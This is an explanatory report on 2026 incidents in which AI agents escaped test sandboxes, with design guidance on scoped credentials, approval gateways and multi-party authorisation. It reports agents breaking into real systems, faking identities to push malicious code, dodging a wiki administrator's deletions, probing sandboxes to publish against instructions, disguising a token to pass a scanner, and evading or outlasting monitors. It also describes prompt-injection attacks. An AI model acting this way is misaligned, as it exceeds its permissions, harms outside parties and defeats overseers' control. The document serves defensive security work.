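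In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude appeared to believe that its targets were simulated. After further experiments, it revised this explanation, concluding that Claude had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the internet was real. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns. Developers therefore can't rely on an agent to notice that a network restriction is missing and restrain itself.

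Live monitoring would probably have helped. Anthropic reports that its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch this behaviour. One of the monitors it uses to review transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

Other developers, including OpenAI, had also used Irregular. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular notified the company on July 29 that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website during a test. Again, a fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake.

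In August, Meta confirmed to Fortune that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular mistakenly gave it internet access. The News reports that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, altered an unnamed company's internal systems. It quotes Irregular as saying the cause was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Meta's spokesperson, who also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular.

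Google's model got into three protected systems during a test run by Irregular in May. Willison notes that Google had known since July but made the incidents public only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. Google says its model ended each intrusion once it determined that the systems belonged to a real company.

Four developers had incidents in tests run by the same supplier. None of them seems to have independently checked whether the machines were offline, which would have been easy. Anthropic has since set requirements for partners to meet before they run unreleased models without the usual hacking safeguards.

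### Internet access on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases people's vigilance, not a technical barrier, had prevented it.

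The agents had been active since July 25. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff terminated all the runs within an hour. Monitoring built specifically for the test could have caught the behaviour sooner, and AISI is now adding it.

AISI had accepted open internet access as a reasonable risk with earlier, weaker models, and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. Its other tests already had finer restrictions on network access. It has decided to require staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default.

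The figure of 10 in 122 is not a reliable estimate of how often agents misbehave. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and reused. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single line of activity. In some runs, faulty task instructions also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules, though agents broke the rules in some correctly configured runs too.

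### September: detected but not stopped

By September, OpenAI had rebuilt much of its security. On September 20, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), a research model was training on a search task. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the system that filters name lookups and reached a public chatbot service. Name lookups are the requests that translate a web address into a machine's location.

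This time monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports the failed shutdown.

OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any successful attempt. Monitoring did catch the model, but without a working stop, it stayed online. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements OpenAI made after July were not enough. The response was still better than in July, when OpenAI took more than twice as long to begin stopping the runs after an alert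 and the agents did far more damage. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models while it checked the repair.

### How much applies to ordinary research?

Most of the serious harm came from hacking tests, in which the testers had told the agents to break into something and had switched off safeguards that normally apply. In preliminary experiments after the July incident, OpenAI found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task when they ran with the instructions and harness of its commercial products. An agent cleaning a dataset would therefore probably attack another company far less often than the agents in these tests did, but the rate can't be estimated from these incidents.

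But ordinary research runs also often lack the safeguards of commercial products, as OpenAI acknowledges. The notes on the package mirror began with tasks involving a spreadsheet and a protein database, and the September model was training to search. In all three tasks, the agent ran into something it couldn't reach, which happens constantly in research.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case closer to everyday work. An agent was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only in the company chat, but the agent followed the contest rules, which said to post them publicly on GitHub. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and published a new training method. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already copied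 the method, and six later record entries cite it. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added monitoring that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately.

Agents also misbehaved on ordinary websites during the summer. In June, OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. When the administrator started deleting their pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup whose title began with "ZZZ". *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents searching US government websites found keys for accessing government data at the Department of Education, and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere without being told to. Neither case appears to have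 exposed government secrets.

The public record is probably incomplete, as Google's delayed disclosure suggests. It also covers the five basic controls unevenly. There is a lot about credentials, network traffic and monitoring, but none of these incidents involved an agent starting a large unapproved training run or stealing the weights of its developer's models. So they provide no evidence on whether requiring approval by several people would stop such a run.

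The table sorts the main incidents by the controls that failed. "Stop" means ending a run once there was reason to.

| Incident | Access rights | Outbound traffic | Monitoring | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package mirror, May to early July | Many jobs shared one credential, which agents turned into administrator rights | The mirror was an indirect path to the internet | Staff saw warning signs in May and received an alert on June 27 | On-call staff let the run continue |
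| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 8 to 13 | Agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed | Direct connections failed, but the rebuilt mirror was still an indirect path | Monitoring of agents' reasoning did not cover the run | Nobody noticed in time |
| OpenAI's own systems, July 19 | A stolen signing key was still readable, and agents could reach stored secrets | Agents created new entry points from the internet | An alert worked | More than five and a half hours passed before responders began stopping the runs |
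| Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google models in Irregular's tests | No failure reported on the developers' side | Test machines were online by mistake | Anthropic and Irregular did not watch the runs live | In some runs the model stopped by itself |
| AISI, July 25 to 28 | No failure reported | Internet access was open on purpose, with too few limits | Only general security monitoring, which took up to three days | Worked within about an hour |
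| OpenAI's research model, September 20 | No failure reported | Filtering of name lookups had a gap | Worked within 15 minutes | Automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours |

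## How can an agent be given only the access its task needs?

OpenAI's agents only needed to download packages from the mirror, but their shared credential also let them write to it. This broke the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. They wrote that every program and user should operate with the fewest privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. Least privilege depends on two of their other design principles, which are to refuse any access that hasn't been explicitly allowed and to check every access.

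Limiting access to what a task needs is easier for an ordinary program than for an agent. An engineer can read a program's code and list the files it opens, but an agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. An agent investigating a failed experiment may need the training log, then a colleague's configuration file, then the source code of the data loader, and nobody could have listed these files beforehand. Companies therefore tend to give agents more access than any single task needs.

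Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the person who asked for the task, the model that chooses the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate. This creates a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. If an agent follows instructions planted in a web page, the storage system receives a valid credential and can't detect that the request came from a stranger. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system should decide whether to allow each tool call when it happens, rather than trust an agent for a whole session because it had a valid credential at the start.

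### Where to narrow access

The coarsest limit is the list of tools that the harness shows the model. An agent that cleans datasets doesn't need to see an email tool. But hiding a tool doesn't disable it, because an agent that can write code may call the same service directly. The service also has to refuse requests that the task doesn't justify.

Most tools bundle several functions, and an agent may need only one of them. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built a team of five agents that pay a small firm's suppliers. The agents ran on seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to memory and devices) with mathematical proofs that it enforces its access rules. One agent could approve payments and another could make them, so neither could pay anyone alone. A storage tool for research could similarly have separate permissions for reading, adding,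 overwriting and deleting data.

Even a permitted function can be dangerous with the wrong arguments, the details an agent fills in, such as a folder name or a number of processors. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that compares each tool call with the agent's task and earlier actions but doesn't inspect most arguments. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. However, 60.4% of the 510 attempts to cause direct harm succeeded, because each needed only one action of a permitted type.

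The next limit is on how much data the agent can retrieve. A database can restrict an agent to certain rows and columns, and a token for a code repository can cover one project. Alhindi describes an attack in which an agent followed instructions planted in a public repository's bug reports and copied private data into a public page. The agent could reach that data because its token covered all of its user's repositories. The system also has to keep a running total of what the agent retrieves, since an agent limited to 1,000 records per request can still collect a million in 1,000 requests. Surapani and colleagues name such totals among the main unsolved problems in the field.

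An agent may hand part of its work to sub-agents. Muruaga computes a sub-agent's permissions as the overlap between what its parent may do and what its own role allows. If the parent can use datasets A and B, and the sub-agent's role allows B and C, the sub-agent gets only B. The sub-agent also inherits every combination of actions forbidden to its parent, plus any forbidden to its role. It inherits the parent's spending so far too, because otherwise an agent could get a fresh budget by starting a sub-agent.

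Common web standards don't narrow an agent's access by themselves. OAuth token exchange, a standard way to swap one access token for another, can record that an agent acts for a particular user. According to Muruaga, token exchange doesn't reduce permissions at each step or account for what the agent has already done.

Agents that each have narrow permissions can still have broad access together. For example, one agent may read confidential files and pass a summary to a second agent, which can post to a public site. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes mapping which agents can influence which others, through messages or shared files, and assessing the permissions of connected agents together. Alhindi's approach can check a whole team of agents before it runs because every connection is fixed in advance. This suits agents in an accounts office better than a research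 agent that starts helpers as it works.

### From an identity to a short-lived credential

A service can apply these limits only if it knows which agent is asking. A workload identity is a cryptographic identity issued to one running job or agent, which distinguishes its requests from all others. A company can use it to issue scoped credentials as follows:

1. When a task starts, the platform creates the agent's sandbox and gives it a certificate and a matching private key. It records which task they belong to and who requested it.
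2. To read a dataset, the harness contacts a token service, presents the certificate and proves that it holds the private key.
3. The token service checks the certificate, confirms that the task is still running and looks up its permissions.
4. It returns a signed token that is valid, for example, for reading one dataset over the next 15 minutes.
5. The storage system checks the signature, the expiry time and the requested action. If they are in order, it sends the data and logs the request under that task's identity.
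6. When the token expires, the harness requests another. If the task has ended or someone has withdrawn the permission, the token service refuses.

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes an open-source platform that gives each agent its own certificate when it starts. By default, the platform stops an agent after five idle minutes and deletes its network identity. Services refuse agents that have no explicit permission. The paper compares the platform's features with those of its competitors but reports no attacks against it.

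The short lifetime limits how long a copied token can be used. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished systems that list the permitted users of each object from those in which users hold unforgeable tickets. An administrator can remove a name from a list at any time, but a signed token is a ticket, and in the simplest designs anyone who copies it can use it until it expires. Some cloud platforms bind a token to the machine that requested it, so a copy fails elsewhere. Shorter lifetimes reduce the risk further, but they make every agent depend on the token service, and if that service fails, work stops within minutes.

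### Using a key without seeing it

Many outside services don't accept workload identities. They issue an API key, a long-lived password for programs, and the agent's requests must include it. A credential proxy is a separate program that holds the key and adds it to those requests.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a proxy that holds the model key for agents at a healthcare technology company. The proxy runs beside the agent in a separate container. The agent sends its model requests to the proxy without a key. The proxy checks the destination, size and rate of requests, adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. Because the key is never in the agent's container, neither a planted instruction nor a careless log entry there can reveal it. The seL4 system has a similar relay for its model requests, and Agyn places each secret only in the container of the tool that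 uses it. Anthropic's early agent service lacked this separation.

A proxy stops an attacker who controls the agent from stealing the key, but the attacker can still send any request the proxy would accept from the agent. If the key can delete a repository and the proxy doesn't block deletions, the agent can still delete it. The proxy therefore needs the same limits on calls and arguments as any other tool. It also needs its own protection, because it can reach places the agent can't, like the package mirror at OpenAI.

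### A permission list for one task

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to fine-tune a small model, which means training an existing model further, so that it answers questions about an internal software library. The model has one billion parameters, and the researcher expects one training run to take eight GPUs (the processors used for training) about six hours. The permission list might look like this:

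| Resource | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Datasets | Read one training set and one test set |
| Models | Read one checkpoint of the base model |
| Output | Create files in one new folder, up to 200 GB; no overwriting or deleting |
| Processors | Submit jobs of up to eight GPUs, with a total of 64 GPU-hours |
| Packages | Download from the package mirror |
| Sub-agents | Start up to two, with no extra permissions and no extra budget |
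| Expiry | 24 hours after the start; each token lasts 15 minutes |

The agent cannot access anything else, including other teams' data and the rest of the checkpoint store. The planned run takes 48 GPU-hours, which leaves 16 for short tests and a failed start. The job scheduler has to track the GPU-hours, because if the limit were written only into the token, an agent could submit two jobs at once and each would appear to fit. The scheduler should also reserve the full 48 hours before the run begins.

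The training job gets its own identity with fewer permissions. It can read the training set and the base model and save checkpoints, but it can't read the test set. This makes the agent less likely to train on the test questions by mistake, which would inflate the results.

Suppose an outsider finds one of the agent's tokens in a log. If the token covers everything on the list and the outsider can reach the company's systems, they have at most 15 minutes to copy the two datasets and the base model or add files to the output folder. They could also start a job that outlasts the token, but the scheduler would stop it when the 64 GPU-hours ran out. Theft of the model may be a serious loss, and no permission list could prevent it, because the task requires reading the model. An attacker who controls the whole sandbox can also request new tokens until the task expires or somebody stops it.

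A shared team credential would expose far more. The outsider could read everything the team can read and replace or delete its datasets and checkpoints. If the team has access to 512 GPUs and nobody notices for 60 hours over a weekend, the outsider could use 30,720 GPU-hours, 480 times the limit on the list. The credential would keep working until staff replaced it, and they would have a reason to wait because replacing it would interrupt every job that used it.

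Investigators would also have trouble finding the source of the leak. Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal, the entity that receives permissions, as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". When a team's agents share a credential, that unit is the whole team, so investigators can't tell from the log which agent made a request.

### What tests of narrower access found

Most of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks such as paying bills, booking travel and answering messages. Attackers plant instructions in the material the agent reads. The benchmark measures how often the attack succeeds and how often the agent still finishes the user's task. A standard run has 97 tasks without attacks and 949 task-attack pairs.

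The systems in these tests restrict agents in different ways. Alhindi uses the seL4 kernel to block calls to tools an agent hasn't been given. Muruaga also forbids certain combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing someone outside the company.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests two policies. One checks the origin of the data behind an action. The other, information-flow control, labels data by trust level and keeps untrusted data out of sensitive actions. *SPA* (2026) has the agent plan its actions first and offers information-flow control as an option. *Twin Agent* (2026) divides the work between parts with different privileges.

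| System | Successful attacks | Effect on the user's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alhindi | Fell from 48% to 7% | No significant loss |
| Muruaga | Data theft fell from 75–100% to 0%, destruction from 38.6% to 4.0%, manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1% | Success fell by 13.9 percentage points, or 8.6 with simulated human approval |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement*, data origin | Below 1% | 62.5% completed, against 83.7% with AgentDojo's built-in defence |
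| *Formal Policy Enforcement*, information-flow control | Below 1% | 33.2% completed, against the same 83.7% |
| *SPA*, planning first | At most 0.4% | 53.0% completed |
| *SPA*, with information-flow control | 0% | 29.0% completed |
| *Twin Agent* | Almost 0% | Slightly higher success than without the defence |

The tests show that enforcement outside the model blocks most planted instructions, but the share of tasks it prevents agents from completing ranges from none to more than half. The rows can't be used to rank the systems because the tests used different models and versions of the attacks.

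*SPA*'s results help explain the large losses. About 81% of the agent's plans reached execution without information-flow control, compared with about 37% with it. When the control stopped a plan, it was usually because the system refused to let text from an untrusted source fill in an argument for a more sensitive tool. Research agents would probably run into this refusal constantly, since much of their work is reading something and acting on it.

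Some tests carried out the attack directly, whether or not the model would have been fooled. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call right after the agent's first legitimate one, in 609 combinations of task and attack. Only 18 succeeded. In 14 of these, the harmful action was of the same type as the user's task, such as creating a calendar entry, and in the other four a rule was missing. Alhindi gave the attacker control of the agent's code and still blocked 73% of attacks. The rest presumably needed only access the agent legitimately had.

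Missing rules may be a bigger problem outside the benchmarks. Removing one forbidden pair from Muruaga's list raised the rate of successful data theft on InjecAgent from 0% to 39.9%. Three to nine forbidden pairs per area were enough for the benchmarks, where the tools and attacks are known. A research cluster has more tools and changes more often, and someone would have to keep the list complete.

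Relying on the model's own judgement is much riskier. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models against 500 attacks each in two set-ups. On average, 90.55% of attacks succeeded when the agent chose its steps one at a time, and 79.05% when it planned first. The more capable models tended to do worse, apparently because they followed the attackers' complex instructions better. But results depend heavily on the attacks. Muruaga cites a contest with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who can try a few hundred times will probably succeed.

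The AgentDojo tests are good evidence that access limits can stop an agent from acting on planted instructions. They don't measure how much such limits hinder research, because none of the tasks involves training a model or exploring an unfamiliar codebase.

### What inspections of real systems found

In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) report on two commercial agent products that their team at IBM Research tried to break into in 2025. The first was an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes fixes. Its developers had restricted it to an approved list of commands and banned some dangerous options. But a few approved commands could start other programs, and the testers used them to run their own code on the assistant's host. From there they could reach copies of other repositories.

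The developers had also relied on human approval, reasoning that anyone who tagged a bug report for the assistant consented to everything it then did. The testers showed that a report could contain instructions that didn't appear on the page people saw, so the person tagging it couldn't know what they were consenting to.

The second product, a platform for building agents, ran users' code in a container with unrestricted outbound access. The container held security certificates and the addresses of internal services, and data left by one session could appear in another.

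Both products gave the agent a limited set of tools but ran those tools on machines with far more access, so a permission list has to cover the machine each tool runs on. Eykholt and colleagues recommend basing access on the circumstances of each request, including the user, the repository's owner, the data's sensitivity and the current task. A fixed role such as "coding assistant" is too broad, because the agent's behaviour changes with what it reads. Two products are a small sample, and the team doesn't name them.

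A March 2026 audit of the healthcare technology company's nine agents, each on its own machine, found more basic problems. One agent's start-up file contained 12 API keys, including one for GitHub. Every program on that machine could also read a second file, which held all the agent's stored credentials. Maiti reports four high-severity findings across three machines, and the automated auditor fixed them the same day. The other six machines had no significant findings.

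These results led to the credential proxy described above. Removing keys from files works only until someone puts them back, whereas an agent behind a proxy has no keys to leave in them. The company was still moving its agents to the new design, so the audit shows why a proxy was needed but not yet how well it works. The auditor was itself an AI agent that could log in to all nine machines, which, as Maiti acknowledges, made it the most valuable target.

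The case closest to everyday research comes from OpenAI. After pausing the model that had published its contest entry on GitHub, the company replayed some of the model's earlier sessions with new safeguards. In one replay, the agent noticed that a computing resource had disappeared. It began logging in to its owner's other machines, then tried and failed to enter machines that belonged to other employees, "without a good reason to do so". OpenAI rated the episode low in severity. It was one of the episodes that the new monitoring missed.

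OpenAI doesn't say why those attempts failed, but the agent could enter its owner's machines because it had inherited its owner's access, which its task doesn't seem to have needed. A credential for that task alone would have kept it out of both sets of machines. In another replay, the agent issued a command to end every process it had permission to end on its machine. The command timed out. If it had run, the damage would have depended on how broad that permission was.

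### When the agent needs more access

The usual approach is to start an agent with narrow access and let it request temporary additions. Researchers have good reason to dislike fixed permission lists, because an agent that stops whenever it needs an unlisted file can't do open-ended work, and a list that covers every possibility doesn't limit much.

InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* describes a gateway that checks each of an agent's requests against written policies. If an action needs human approval, the gateway marks it as pending. A person decides in a separate system, such as the company's chat, and the agent can try again only after that system issues a signed approval. The approved action runs in a temporary environment that is deleted afterwards. The article presents this as a design to learn from, not a finished product.

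The approval also has to be specific. In Muruaga's system, it works once and only for the exact action, arguments and session that the person approved, so an agent can't use permission to read one checkpoint to read another. The system decides which actions need approval by adding up weighted scores for how irreversible an action is, how much it affects and how sensitive the data is. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.5, reading a public dataset might score 0, 0.1 and 0.1, for an average of 0.07, and proceed without approval. Deleting a shared checkpoint might score 1, 0.6 and 0.7, for an average of 0.77, and need a person's approval.

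Some evidence suggests that requests recover lost work. In Muruaga's AgentDojo test, simulated approval reduced the loss in task success by more than a third, from 13.9 to 8.6 percentage points. *APPA* (2026) tests a system that offers the agent a way to continue after a refusal. On a set of long office tasks, removing one of the system's recovery features cut task success to 35.0% and removing another cut it to 56.5%, although no attacks succeeded in either case. *APPA* concludes that "utility comes from recovery, not blocking alone".

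But human approvers, unlike simulated ones, take time to answer and get tired. OpenAI's researchers often run four or more agents at once. If each agent made five requests an hour, a researcher running four would have to make a decision every three minutes, and would probably start approving without reading. Teams will also bypass a slow gateway, according to InfoQ, which therefore aims for automatic policy decisions in under a tenth of a second. A human decision takes far longer. Eykholt and colleagues found a similar risk in complicated rules: the many layers of permissions in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, make users more likely to weaken them or set them up wrongly.

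A company can reduce the number of requests by granting broad access where mistakes would do little harm. It can let agents read most low-sensitivity code and data, and give them private copies to alter freely. It can then require human approval for only a few actions, such as reading the weights of a major model, changing shared data or exceeding a compute budget. This approach probably suits research well, because it is usually harder to predict what an agent will need to read than where it will need to write. However, it also lets a hijacked agent read more, so the network limits matter more.

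Approvers also need reliable information. An agent requesting access will describe its request in favourable terms, and, as the case of the GitHub assistant showed, people may not see the text that prompted an action. The gateway should therefore show approvers the exact resource, action and duration, taken from the request itself, and keep the agent's explanation separate.

Permission requests work least well when the harm comes from a series of steps. OpenAI describes an agent that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked its first attempt because it contained an access token, so the agent disguised the token. A person approving each step separately might have accepted them all. Muruaga's rules on combinations catch some of these sequences, but they apply only within a single session, so an agent can evade them by spreading its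 actions over two. A time limit on each permission makes this harder, because the first permission may expire before the agent obtains the second.

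## Who should approve a large training run, and how is approval enforced?

The agent in the fine-tuning example could use 64 GPU-hours. A run that trains a large model from scratch can use more than 10,000 times as many, but it needs much the same access to read data, run code and save checkpoints. A scoped credential can limit the size of a run, but somebody has to decide when an agent may exceed that limit. One person's approval is a weak safeguard for the largest runs because that person may be careless, dishonest or misled.

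### From two keys to *k*-of-*n* approval

Multi-party authorisation usually follows a *k*-of-*n* rule: an action goes ahead once any *k* of *n* authorised people approve it. A two-of-five rule lets work continue when three approvers are unavailable, while preventing anyone from starting the action alone.

Saltzer and Schroeder included separation of privilege among their design principles in 1975. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes, which need two keys, and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can defeat the protection.

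Google requires a second person's approval for sensitive access and risky commands on the computers that run its services. As Barrett, Joyner and colleagues explain in *Design for Least Privilege*, a second person can catch mistakes, and a dishonest employee risks discovery and discipline. An outside attacker has to compromise another person or write a change that survives review. According to Google's description of its production systems, last updated in June 2024, staff who want access to a sensitive service must give a business reason and get another authorised person's approval. The access is temporary and typically lasts less than a day. Staff send most commands through a proxy, which runs safe ones immediately and holds risky ones, such as deleting data, until a second person approves them.

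Google's system counts the requester as one of the two people involved, so if an agent makes the request, the same rule requires only one human. To match Google's standard, the agent's owner must endorse the request and someone else must approve it. A stricter rule would treat the owner as the requester and require two more people to approve. That seems reasonable for the largest runs, because the owner wants the result and may have told the agent what to ask for.

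### Which actions need several approvers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices recommends that two or more administrators cooperate on security-critical tasks. It doesn't list the tasks. For research agents, they should include at least these, besides large training runs:

- Copying model weights out of their protected store. Nobody can recall a copy once it has left. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (May 2025) names two-party authorisation for access to weights among more than 100 security controls.
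- Changing a monitor, including which runs it covers and who receives its alerts. Anyone who can exempt a run from monitoring can hide what it does.
- Raising an agent's own limits, such as its compute budget or the network destinations it may reach. Otherwise an agent could get around every other rule by first obtaining a higher limit.
- Switching off a safeguard for a test, as OpenAI did with its hacking filters before the Hugging Face break-in.
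- Changing the approval rules or the list of approvers.

Each approval should cover one specific action. Barrett and colleagues note that approvers can be much more confident about what they are authorising when the request goes through a narrow interface that does one thing. A request to start one run is easier to judge than a request to let an agent use the cluster for a month, which could cover hundreds of runs.

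### How large is large?

Developers often measure training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they take. Suppose a company requires multi-party authorisation for runs of 10^24 operations or more. A GPU that sustains 4×10^14 operations per second is working at about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a processor announced in 2022. A thousand of them perform 4×10^17 operations per second, so the run takes

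10^24 ÷ (4×10^17) = 2.5×10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

A training run of this size takes less than three days on 10,000 GPUs. A run that starts on a Friday evening could finish before anyone discusses it at a weekly meeting, so approval has to come before the run starts.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with 20 billion parameters reaches the threshold of 10^24 operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens. An agent could keep each job under the threshold by training the model on 500 billion tokens at a time, which takes 6×10^22 operations, or 6% of the threshold. If each job continued from the previous job's checkpoint, 20 jobs would use 1.2×10^24 operations and produce a model trained on 10 trillion tokens.

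Engineers also split long runs for convenience, so this isn't necessarily an attempt to evade the rule. Either way, the limit has to count cumulative use as well as the size of each job. In this example, the first 16 jobs total 9.6×10^23 operations, and the scheduler would refuse the seventeenth until people approved it.

The scheduler needs to total compute by project, to catch several agents dividing one run, and by requester, to catch one agent spreading its jobs over several projects. Jobs that sub-agents submit should count towards the total of the person who owns the parent agent. A company could also record with each checkpoint how much compute went into it and its predecessors, which would catch a run that changed both project and requester.

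Cumulative limits also catch a lot of harmless work. A team that keeps 512 GPUs busy reaches 10^24 operations in about eight weeks, even if it runs only small experiments. A sensible response is to let approvers grant the team a compute budget for the next few months, with a separate cap on the share any single model may use.

The number of operations is also an incomplete measure of risk. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces what scores well, can change a capable model's behaviour with far less compute than its original training took. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) therefore bases its condition on the kind of run, and calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. A company could use both conditions and require approval if a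 run exceeds the compute limit or starts from one of its most capable models. Neither condition would have covered OpenAI's hacking tests in July, which were evaluations and not training runs, so switching off a safeguard needs its own place on the list.

### Tying the approval to the job

Approval offers little protection if the agent can change the job afterwards. A scheduler can prevent this by accepting only the exact job that people approved:

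1. The agent files a request that states the run's purpose, code version, container image, datasets, starting checkpoint, number of GPUs and maximum duration.
2. The approval system replaces names whose meaning can change, such as "the latest dataset", with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and changing the file changes the hash.
3. The system computes a hash of the whole request. Each approver reads the request and signs that hash with a private key.
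4. The agent submits the job together with the signatures. The scheduler computes the hash again from the job it has received. It checks that enough different people from the current list have signed and that the approval is unused and still valid.
5. If everything matches, the scheduler reserves the approved processors and marks the approval as used. If anything differs, it refuses the job.

For the 29-day run, the approvers might allow 1,000 GPUs for up to 32 days, or 768,000 GPU-hours, and require the job to start within a week. If the agent replaced the dataset after approval, the hashes would no longer match and the job wouldn't start. The approval expires after a week because somebody may later find a security flaw in the sandbox or discover that a dataset contains private records.

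The scheduler must also ignore the agent's account of what people agreed to. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) makes it a design principle that an approval in an agent's memory must not replace the authorisation record.

Machines fail during long training runs, so the approval should let the job restart from its own latest checkpoint within the same budget. Engineers may want to adjust a setting such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, so the request can specify a permitted range. A change to the code needs new approval, but the approvers can review just the change. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its training data during the run, so nobody can hash that data in advance. The request has to specify the exact tasks, scoring code and sandbox instead.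 Hashes also don't cover code that the job downloads after it starts, which is another reason to restrict outbound traffic.

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the closest published precedent. Borg assigns jobs to Google's machines, and Binary Authorization checks that code and configuration meet minimum standards when staff deploy them. In its strictest form, it accepts only programs verifiably built from code that a colleague has reviewed. This ties a job to reviewed code, but not to an approved purpose or amount of compute.

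Google acknowledges that the check can slow early development and experiments that don't use sensitive data, so some jobs always run without it. To limit the risk, Google tries to keep jobs with different security requirements on separate machines. An AI developer could similarly let agents start small experiments freely on one group of machines and require signatures for every job on the group that is large enough for major runs.

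These controls work only if jobs can't bypass the scheduler. An administrator who can log in to the GPU machines directly can start a program there without any signatures. Google has removed this kind of access for most of its staff, and the few teams that still have it need a second person's approval. An agent with the kind of administrator access that OpenAI's agents gained in July could probably bypass the scheduler or change its rules.

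The approvers' own computers are another weak point. Barrett and colleagues warn that when all approvers use the same kind of centrally managed workstation, an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into several and approve the request from each. For very risky operations, they propose that the requester confirm on a separately secured phone. This doesn't stop a dishonest requester, who controls both devices, so they suggest combining it with a second person's approval.

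### How much a second approver helps

If two approvers each approve 10% of bad requests and their errors are independent, both will approve a given bad request 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

In practice, some bad requests will fool everyone. Every reviewer who relied on OpenAI's safety case in September, for example, would have shared its false assumption about internet access. Suppose 5% of bad requests are of this kind, and that each approver independently passes 10% of the rest. One approver then lets through

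0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%,

while two let through

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 5.95%, or about 6%.

The second approver still prevents more than half of the wrong approvals, but a third would lower the rate of wrong approvals only to 5.1%. The table extends the example to other approval rules and shows how often each rule would reject good requests, assuming that each approver wrongly rejects 5% of them.

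| Rule | Bad requests approved, independent errors | Bad requests approved if 5% fool everyone | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 14.5% | 5% |
| Two approvers, both must agree | 1% | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| Three approvers, all must agree | 0.1% | 5.1% | 14.3% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| Any two of ten | 26.4% | 30.1% | Almost 0% |

The last row assumes that the requester can ask all ten people and needs only two to agree. This is worse than having a single approver, because someone with a bad request has ten chances to find two careless people, and an agent can easily message all ten. A company with a large pool of approvers should therefore have the system choose whom to ask, or let one refusal stop the request. OpenAI's guidelines take the second approach by giving a veto to each senior leader who reviews a safety case, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*,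 a Chinese-language news report.

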